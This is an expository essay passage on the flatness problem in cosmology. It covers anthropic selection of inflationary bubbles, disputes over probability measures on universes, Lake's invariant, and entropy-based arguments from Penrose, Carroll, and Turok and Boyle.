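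Helbig explains in *Life, the Multiverse, and Fine-Tuning* that if life is possible only within a narrow range of values, a large and varied collection of universes is enough to explain why we observe a value in that range, however rare such universes are. If the range is wide, one also has to show that the value we observe is typical of those that allow life. For Ω the range is wide. In 1974 Hawking could say only that the density of luminous matter was within a factor of 100 of the critical density, which observer selection easily explains. Selection does not, by itself, explain the much closer agreement that astronomers have found since.

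Freivogel and colleagues answered the objection by applying selection to the length of inflation instead of to Ω. They assumed that our universe began as a bubble in an older space that inflates forever. String theory seems to allow an enormous variety of such bubbles, which physicists call the landscape. A new bubble is almost pure curvature, with Ω close to zero, and it stays empty unless it inflates. Inflation lasts long only if the energy curve is unusually flat, so most bubbles should inflate very little.

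To estimate how little, they took the simplest energy curve, a straight slope, and gave equal probability to every value of its height, steepness and length up to the natural limits set by gravity. They kept only the combinations that produce density ripples of the observed strength. The probability of N e-folds then falls as 1/N⁴, so doubling N makes the probability sixteen times smaller. A factor of four comes from the gentler slope, and another factor of four comes from the lower energy needed to keep the ripples at the same strength.

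In 2005 the limit on curvature was 1 − Ω < 0.02, which requires at least 62 e-folds. The model gives a chance of only about 10^(−11.5) for that many, and Freivogel and colleagues describe this as the flatness problem in their model. (Roughly half of those powers of ten come from matching the strength of the ripples, not from the length of inflation.) But a bubble with too little inflation contains nobody. Dwarf galaxies need about 59.5 e-folds, and typical galaxies about one more. Adding up 1/N⁴ over all values above a threshold gives a total proportional to 1/N³, so among bubbles with more than 59.5 e-folds, the share with more than 62 is

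(59.5/62)³ ≈ 0.88

The chance is so much better than one in a hundred because a bubble that inflates long enough for galaxies to form will usually inflate for at least 2.5 e-folds more than they require, and 2.5 extra e-folds make space about 150 times flatter.

Better measurements have hardly changed the result, because a tenfold tighter limit on curvature requires only 1.15 more e-folds. Today's limit of about 0.005 is four times tighter than the one used in 2005, which raises the requirement to about 62.7 e-folds and lowers the chance from 88 to 85 per cent. If astronomers showed that |Ω_k| is below 10⁻⁵, the chance would still be 74 per cent. This answers the objection, but it also means that finding space to be ever flatter could never be strong evidence against the theory.

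On this account inflation and selection are partners, because selection explains why we find ourselves where inflation lasted long enough.

### How to count universes

The 88 per cent figure depends on a measure, a rule for assigning probabilities to the different bubbles, and cosmologists have not agreed on one. A space that inflates for ever produces infinitely many bubbles of every kind, so the share that are as flat as ours depends on how one counts them, just as the share of even numbers among whole numbers depends on the order in which one lists them. Freivogel and colleagues called this an important open problem and did not weight the bubbles by volume.

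Such a weighting would make a great difference. Each e-fold multiplies the volume of space by about 20, so if larger bubbles count for more, the longest inflation wins easily. Buniy and colleagues point out that curvature would then probably be too small ever to measure. They also think it plausible that the number of suitable energy curves falls exponentially with the number of e-folds. If it fell by a factor of e for each one, only about 4 per cent of the bubbles with dwarf galaxies would be as flat as ours, and the original objection would be back. So the calculation shows that selection could account for the flatness we see, given a fairly mild assumption about how rare long inflation is. It gives no independent reason to accept that assumption. (Whether anyone can justify a probability distribution for Ω itself is a separate dispute.)

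Some critics object to anthropic reasoning itself. In 1979 the astrophysicists Bernard Carr and Martin Rees complained that it was "entirely post hoc" and had not yet predicted anything. Weinberg's limit on Λ later weakened the complaint, because he published it eleven years before astronomers found a value within it. The complaint still applies to curvature, because cosmologists already knew that space was nearly flat when Freivogel and colleagues did their calculation.

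The philosopher Ernan McMullin raised a different objection in *Anthropic Explanation in Cosmology* (2005), arguing that a necessary condition is not an explanation. We could not exist in a short-lived universe, but that does not tell us why there is a long-lived one. The explanation has to come from the ensemble of universes, and in 1973 there was no independent reason to believe in it. McMullin found it easier to accept universes that differ only in density, which a single theory might produce, than universes with different laws, and flatness requires only the first kind. He also noted the irony that inflation, which Guth had proposed to avoid special starting conditions, revived anthropic reasoning by suggesting where other universes might come from.

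McMullin's criticism is therefore more damaging to the 1973 argument than to its successor. Inflation has some independent observational support, and in many versions it continues forever in some regions. But the evidence concerns the last sixty or so e-folds of inflation in our own past, and does not establish that other bubbles exist.

### Testing the sign of the curvature

The bubble theory makes one testable prediction about curvature, which is that a bubble universe should be open, however slightly. In 1980 Sidney Coleman and Frank De Luccia worked out how a bubble forms by quantum tunnelling, and the symmetry of their solution determines the shape of space inside. The points where the inflaton has rolled equally far form a surface, which someone living in the bubble would experience as space at a single moment. This surface is infinite and negatively curved, even though the bubble looks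 from outside like a finite, growing ball.

In 2012 Guth and Yasunori Nomura, and separately Matthew Kleban and Marjolein Schillo, argued that an Ω_k below −0.0001, meaning clear positive curvature, would count strongly against most forms of eternal inflation. Values much closer to zero would be uninformative, because ordinary density ripples can make the visible part of a flat universe look slightly curved in either direction. A value above 0.0001 would fit a bubble that inflated for only slightly longer than the minimum. In the model of Freivogel and colleagues, there is about a 9 per cent chance, given today's limits, that the curvature is that large.

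Buniy and colleagues had already questioned whether bubbles have to be open. Coleman and De Luccia's solution describes the most likely way to tunnel, but other ways are possible. If a bubble starts out expanding a little more slowly for its density, the space inside it is closed. Such bubbles may be extremely rare, but some would start out nearly flat and might need only 40 e-folds, instead of 60, to end up like our universe. If energy curves that give 40 e-folds are common enough, they could make up for how rare the bubbles are, and a universe like ours would be about as likely to be closed as open.

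Coleman and De Luccia calculated the tunnelling in imaginary time, a common mathematical device, then converted the result back to ordinary time to find the shape of space. In 2020 Sebastián Céspedes, Senarath de Alwis, Francesco Muia and Fernando Quevedo did the calculation in ordinary time throughout. They found nothing to prevent the new universe from being closed, and argued that this was the more natural result. Their calculation relies on a highly simplified version of quantum gravity, so it does not overturn the usual prediction of an open universe, but it makes the test less decisive than it looked in 2012. The DESI data weakly favour an open universe, which might be compatible with both calculations, since Céspedes and his colleagues did not show that every bubble must be closed.

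## Arguments that near-flatness was never improbable, and the replies

The explanations from inflation and observer selection both rest on the assumption that near-flatness needs explaining. In 1994 the physicists H. T. Cho and Ronald Kantowski published what seems to be the first paper to deny this, and a small literature has followed, much of it by specialists in general relativity. The critics accept the growth law and the measurements but deny that anyone has shown a nearly flat universe to be unlikely. Helbig found that most of the cosmology books he owned present the problem as if nobody had ever questioned it.

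### Every universe with a big bang starts at Ω = 1

The simplest objection to the fine-tuning version of the problem is that Ω had to start close to 1. In any Friedmann model that contains matter and begins with a big bang, the density term in the Friedmann equation grows faster than the curvature term as we go back in time, so Ω approaches 1 however curved the universe later becomes. Holman points out that this includes universes that are far from flat today. One with Ω = 0.001 today would still have matched the critical density at the Planck time to more than fifty decimal places.

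In 2005 Ronald Adler and James Overduin compared this with a particle falling towards a mass M. If the particle is at distance r and moving at speed v, the ratio 2GM/(rv²) equals 1 at exactly escape speed. Conservation of energy gives v² = 2GM/r + 2E, where E is the particle's constant energy per kilogram. As r shrinks, the first term becomes much larger than the second, so the ratio approaches 1 whatever E is. If the particle falls from rest a million kilometres from a point mass, the ratio is 1.000001 when it is one kilometre from the centre. If it starts from the same place but moves inwards at 1.4 times escape speed, the ratio at one kilometre is 0.999999. Neither result requires a finely tuned starting speed. Ω obeys the same formula, with the scale factor in place of r and curvature in place of energy.

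Guth had already granted the point. In the appendix to his 1981 paper he accepted that an early Ω very close to 1 is only to be expected, if one trusts the equations all the way back. But he thought that anyone who took this view should describe a universe by quantities that stay the same as it expands, and then explain those. (In the falling-particle case, this would mean asking why the particle has the energy it has.)

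For a universe full of radiation, one such quantity is the radius of curvature multiplied by the temperature. The radius grows exactly as fast as the temperature falls, so the product is constant. In suitable units it is roughly the number of photon wavelengths that fit in the radius. Guth's limits on Ω imply that it is at least about 2 × 10²⁸, which is equivalent to his minimum entropy of 10⁸⁶. Today's limit on curvature raises this minimum to about 2 × 10³⁰. Guth held that a pure number so far from 1 needs an explanation.

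Helbig replies that this only restates that the universe is big. He argues that physicists have good reason to be suspicious of an extreme number when it comes from two large quantities that almost cancel, but nothing cancels here. And without a theory of quantum gravity, nobody knows what size a typical universe should be. Guth's restatement avoids the objection about Ω = 1, but whether a huge universe is surprising still depends on which sizes were probable.

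### Which universes are probable

Dicke's numbers look alarming if every value of Ω at one second was equally likely. Cho and Kantowski argued that this assumption comes from a bad choice of variable. They measured distances between possible universes with a geometry that Bryce DeWitt had defined in 1967 for his work on quantum gravity, and found that a wide range of universes fall within a small interval of Ω around 1. In 1995 Evrard and Coles reached a similar conclusion. They argued that a uniform prior over Ω (equal probabilities for all values, assigned before seeing any data) breaks the physicist Edwin Jaynes's rule that a person who knows nothing should choose the prior that assumes the least.

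In a universe containing only matter, the ratio (1 − Ω)/Ω grows in proportion to the scale factor, so a prior that is uniform in Ω at one second is no longer uniform at two seconds. Anyone who adopts it has to explain why that moment is special. A prior that gives equal weight to every power of ten in the ratio keeps its form as space expands. It makes a deviation of around 10⁻¹⁶ as likely as one of around 0.1, which removes the reason for calling near-flatness improbable. But it does not make near-flatness probable, because it gives just as much weight to every power of ten close to Ω = 0, and its total weight is infinite.

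Gary Gibbons, Hawking and John Stewart found a less arbitrary starting point in 1987. Physicists describe the state of a mechanical system as a point in phase space, whose coordinates are the positions and momenta of the system's parts. As time passes, a region of phase space may stretch and twist, but its volume stays the same. Physicists use this conserved volume, the Liouville measure, to decide which states of a gas are typical. Gibbons, Hawking and Stewart extended it to whole histories of the universe. The histories are like streamlines in an incompressible fluid. To measure a set of them, one adds up the flow through a surface, such as all the states with a given Hubble rate, and the answer is the same whichever surface one picks.

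Carroll's *In What Sense Is the Early Universe Fine-Tuned?* (2014) works this out for Friedmann models with a single uniform field. Close to flatness, the density of histories is proportional to 1/|Ω_k|^(5/2). Each tenfold step towards flatness therefore contains about 32 times (10^(3/2)) as many histories as the one before. The steps never end, so the nearly flat universes have infinite measure and the more curved ones have finite measure. Carroll and Heywood Tam concluded in 2010 that almost all such universes are flat, and Carroll calls the flatness problem "simply a mistake".

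The exponent reflects the fact that, at a given Hubble rate, a flatter universe has a larger radius of curvature, and the measure grows as the cube of that radius. Under this measure, very large universes are typical, so we should expect Guth's large number.

The measure's total is infinite, so one cannot divide by it to get a probability. In 2008 Gibbons and Neil Turok left out the universes that are too flat to tell apart, and calculated that the chance of N e-folds of inflation is about e^(−3N), or 10⁻⁷⁸ for sixty e-folds. Carroll and Tam started from the same measure but kept only the flat universes, and they reached very different conclusions about inflation. Carroll admits that their first method was faulty, because the answer changed with the choice of surface, and that it took later work to repair it. With the repaired measure, a great deal of inflation is typical if the inflaton's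 energy rises without limit as the field increases, but only a little is typical if the energy curve is shaped like a cosine.

Joshua Schiffrin and Robert Wald argued in 2012 that such results are untrustworthy. The answer depends strongly on how one cuts off the infinity, and no physical principle determines the right cutoff. They also questioned the comparison with a gas. The Liouville measure works for a gas because the gas has had time to move through its available states, whereas the universe as a whole has not.

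The philosopher McCoy, in *Does inflation solve the hot big bang model's fine-tuning problems?*, finds the objection about infinities compelling and adds two more. First, it is unclear which universes to count, since one could include every solution of general relativity or only the Friedmann models. Second, we can observe only one universe, so we cannot check the probabilities against frequencies. These objections weaken the claim that flatness is improbable as much as they weaken Carroll's claim that it is probable. Carroll uses the measure more modestly than his conclusion suggests, as a way to look for clues. In his view, we learn little from a feature that looks typical, but one that looks very untypical may point to new physics.

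### Explaining flatness without probabilities

The puzzle may not need probabilities. In *Finely tuned models sacrifice explanatory depth*, Azhar and Loeb (2020) argue that an explanation is deeper if a wider range of starting values would have led to the same result. The big bang model of the early 1970s gives a flat universe today only for a tiny range of early densities, while inflation gives one for a wide range, so they conclude that inflation explains flatness more deeply. They believe that the history of science supports them, citing the replacement of Ptolemy's astronomy and the theory of quarks, which brought order to a confusing variety of particles. Loeb also co-wrote the 2013 criticism of how inflation begins.

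This fits the way physicists talk about the problem and does not require an ensemble of universes. But one still has to decide how to measure a range, and Azhar and Loeb accept that the choice is partly subjective. The big bang model requires Ω at one second to lie in an extremely narrow interval, but when the same condition is expressed in terms of the radius of curvature, any value above a certain minimum will do, which doesn't sound like tuning.

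McCoy also thinks the best argument that there is a problem is that the big bang explanation is fragile. It depends on conditions that we can't observe with any telescope, and it would fail completely if they had been slightly different. But he warns that one can make a theory explain more just by restricting what it allows. For example, a law stating that k is always zero would make flatness inevitable, but few people would find that a deep explanation.

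### How long a universe stays nearly flat

The instability version raises a different question, because Ω did not have to stay near 1 even if it had to start there. Helbig finds it odd that physicists counted instability against Einstein's static universe, which Arthur Eddington showed to be unstable in 1930, yet many took the instability of the flat, matter-only universe as a reason to believe that our universe was exactly like it.

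Wolfgang Rindler, in a 2001 textbook, looked at how long the drift takes in a closed universe with only matter and no Λ. Let θ run from 0 at the big bang, through π at the greatest size, to 2π at the final collapse. Then

Ω = 2/(1 + cos θ), and the age is proportional to θ − sin θ.

Ω reaches 10 when cos θ is −0.8, which makes θ about 2.50 and θ − sin θ about 1.90. At maximum size, θ − sin θ is π, so Ω stays below 10 for 1.90/π, or 60 per cent, of the expansion. Since the collapse mirrors the expansion, Ω is also below 10 for 60 per cent of the universe's whole life. Ω becomes infinite only for an instant at the turning point, when expansion stops and the critical density falls to zero. Helbig (2011), in *Is there a flatness problem in classical cosmology?*, extends the argument to all models that recollapse, with or without Λ, and concludes that a typical observer in one of them should not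 expect to find a very large Ω.

This argument works well against the puzzle as Dicke and Peebles posed it, when the data allowed Ω to be anywhere within a factor of about thirty of 1, but badly against modern measurements. By the same formulas, Ω is below 2 for 18 per cent of such a universe's life, but within half a per cent of 1 for only about one part in 7,000 of it.

Universes that expand for ever need separate treatment. In 2005 Kayll Lake drew attention to a combination of density parameters that never changes:

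α = 27Ω_m²Ω_Λ / (4|Ω_k|³)

Here Ω_m and Ω_Λ are the parts of Ω that come from matter and from the cosmological constant. As space expands, Ω_m varies as 1/(a³H²), Ω_Λ as 1/H² and Ω_k as 1/(a²H²). The numerator and denominator of α both vary as 1/(a⁶H⁶), so α stays constant. In a closed universe, α is proportional to Λ times the square of the total mass. A closed universe that began with a big bang recollapses if α is below 1 and expands for ever if α is above 1.

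In the second case, Ω begins at 1, rises to a peak and then returns to 1 as Λ takes over. With a little algebra, the Friedmann equation gives the height of the peak:

Ω_max = 1 + 1/(α^(1/3) − 1)

Ω can reach 10 only if α lies between 1 and 1.37. If α is more than 8, Ω never reaches 2. Holman describes this as fine-tuning in reverse, because a strongly curved universe is now the one that needs a special value of α. He calculates from Planck's data that α is above about 3 million in our universe. If our universe is closed, Ω has never been more than about 0.7 per cent above 1 and never will be.

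Lake's argument explains well why a closed universe with a cosmological constant should not be strongly curved, but it is less good at explaining why ours is so flat. For Ω to stay below 1.01 at all times, α must be more than about a million, and nobody has shown that values in the millions are more natural than values around 10. Since α increases with the mass of the universe, asking why α is so large again raises the question of why the universe is so large.

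The argument is also weaker for open universes. If α is below about 0.001 in an open universe, Ω falls below 0.1 before Λ raises it again, and if Λ is zero, Ω keeps falling towards zero. Helbig replies that stars burn out, so observers exist only while such a universe is fairly young. That may well be right, but it relies on observer selection, which the critics had hoped to avoid.

### Changing the density and nothing else

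Dicke's warning about universes that collapse or thin out too soon seems to hold up against these arguments. Helbig's own example appears to support it, since one extra kilogram per cubic metre when the universe is one second old leads to an early collapse. But Helbig thinks people draw the wrong lesson from this. The two sides of the Friedmann equation have to balance, so the density can't change on its own. If the expansion rate stays the same, the extra density has to come with positive curvature, which turns an infinite flat universe into a finite closed one.

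That universe would have a radius of curvature of about 1.3 × 10¹³ metres at one second and a total mass of about 3 × 10⁴⁹ kilograms, roughly 1/30,000 of the mass of the matter in the observable universe. Helbig argues that such a universe is not a slightly altered version of ours, and that its early collapse is no evidence that ours narrowly avoided collapsing early too. A small change to a universe that is already ten billion years old would correspond to a far smaller change at one second, and one second has no special status in classical cosmology.

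Helbig is right that the example compares two very different universes. But a defender of the problem can still ask why the universe is so massive and long-lived. Helbig again replies that observers need an old universe. A defender can also argue that the Planck time is a special moment after all, because classical physics starts to apply then. Helbig answers that no theory predicts which values of Ω were likely then. This is true for now, though a theory of quantum gravity might provide such a prediction.

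### The universe's uniformity

Helbig concedes that it is "not completely clear" whether the critics' arguments can explain why Ω is within a per cent or so of 1. The figures for the recollapsing universe and for α suggest that the arguments cannot explain this without a further assumption about which universes are probable.

Holman thinks we need to explain why the universe began almost perfectly uniform, rather than why its early Ω was close to 1. All the arguments about Ω assume a Friedmann model, and once we know that the universe began so uniform, an early Ω close to 1 follows automatically. Roger Penrose has pressed the question of this initial uniformity since the 1970s, using entropy, which measures how many microscopic arrangements would look the same on a large scale. A gas in a box gains entropy by spreading out. Under gravity, matter instead gains entropy by clumping together,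 and black holes have the highest entropy of all.

Carroll puts the entropy of the visible universe at about 10⁸⁸ in its early stages and 10¹⁰³ today, mostly in giant black holes. If all the matter were in one black hole, the entropy would be about 10¹²². The number of possible arrangements grows exponentially with entropy, so uniform beginnings are a very small share of the possibilities. Penrose estimates that share at one part in 10^(10^123), which makes the one part in 10⁵⁹ for flatness negligible by comparison.

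Carroll reaches a similar conclusion using the measure on histories. If a ripple in the density was slight when the universe became transparent, the chance that it was also slight when the energy was around 10¹⁶ GeV is about 10⁻⁶⁶. There are roughly a million independent ripples, so the chance for all of them is about 10^(−66,000,000). Carroll argues that inflation cannot improve these odds by itself, because the measure of the histories that are smooth at late times is the same whatever happened earlier. He still thinks inflation helps, because it gives a theory of the beginning a simpler initial state to explain. At the Planck density, the region that became our visible universe could have been one Planck length across with inflation, but would have been about a centimetre across without it.

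Such reasoning about the past is risky. Carroll notes that most of the microscopic histories that lead to a half-melted ice cube in a glass begin with plain water, yet we rightly assume that the ice cube was once larger. Schiffrin and Wald see this as a reason not to use the measure to work out what the past was probably like. Carroll takes it to show how special the past must have been. Holman and Penrose further conclude that a theory of quantum gravity should include a law that makes the beginning of the universe uniform. If they are right, the near-flatness of the early universe needs no separate explanation.

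Turok and Latham Boyle proposed in 2022 that entropy could explain both the uniformity and the flatness. In the 1970s Gibbons and Hawking found a way to calculate the entropy of a whole spacetime from its behaviour in imaginary time, and applied it to black holes and to an empty universe with a cosmological constant. Turok and Boyle extended the method to universes that also contain radiation, matter and curvature. They found that the entropy is higher for universes that are flat and uniform and have a small positive Λ. If a higher entropy makes a universe more probable, then ours is typical, and no process like inflation is needed to flatten it.

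Turok and Boyle's entropy describes the universe's entire history, whereas Penrose's describes its state at one time, so the two claims are not the opposites they appear to be. Turok and Boyle's calculation depends on a special condition at the big bang, which makes the universe after it a mirror image of one before it. The calculation also uses entropy to judge how probable a universe is, which raises McCoy's question of what such a probability means when there is only one universe to observe.
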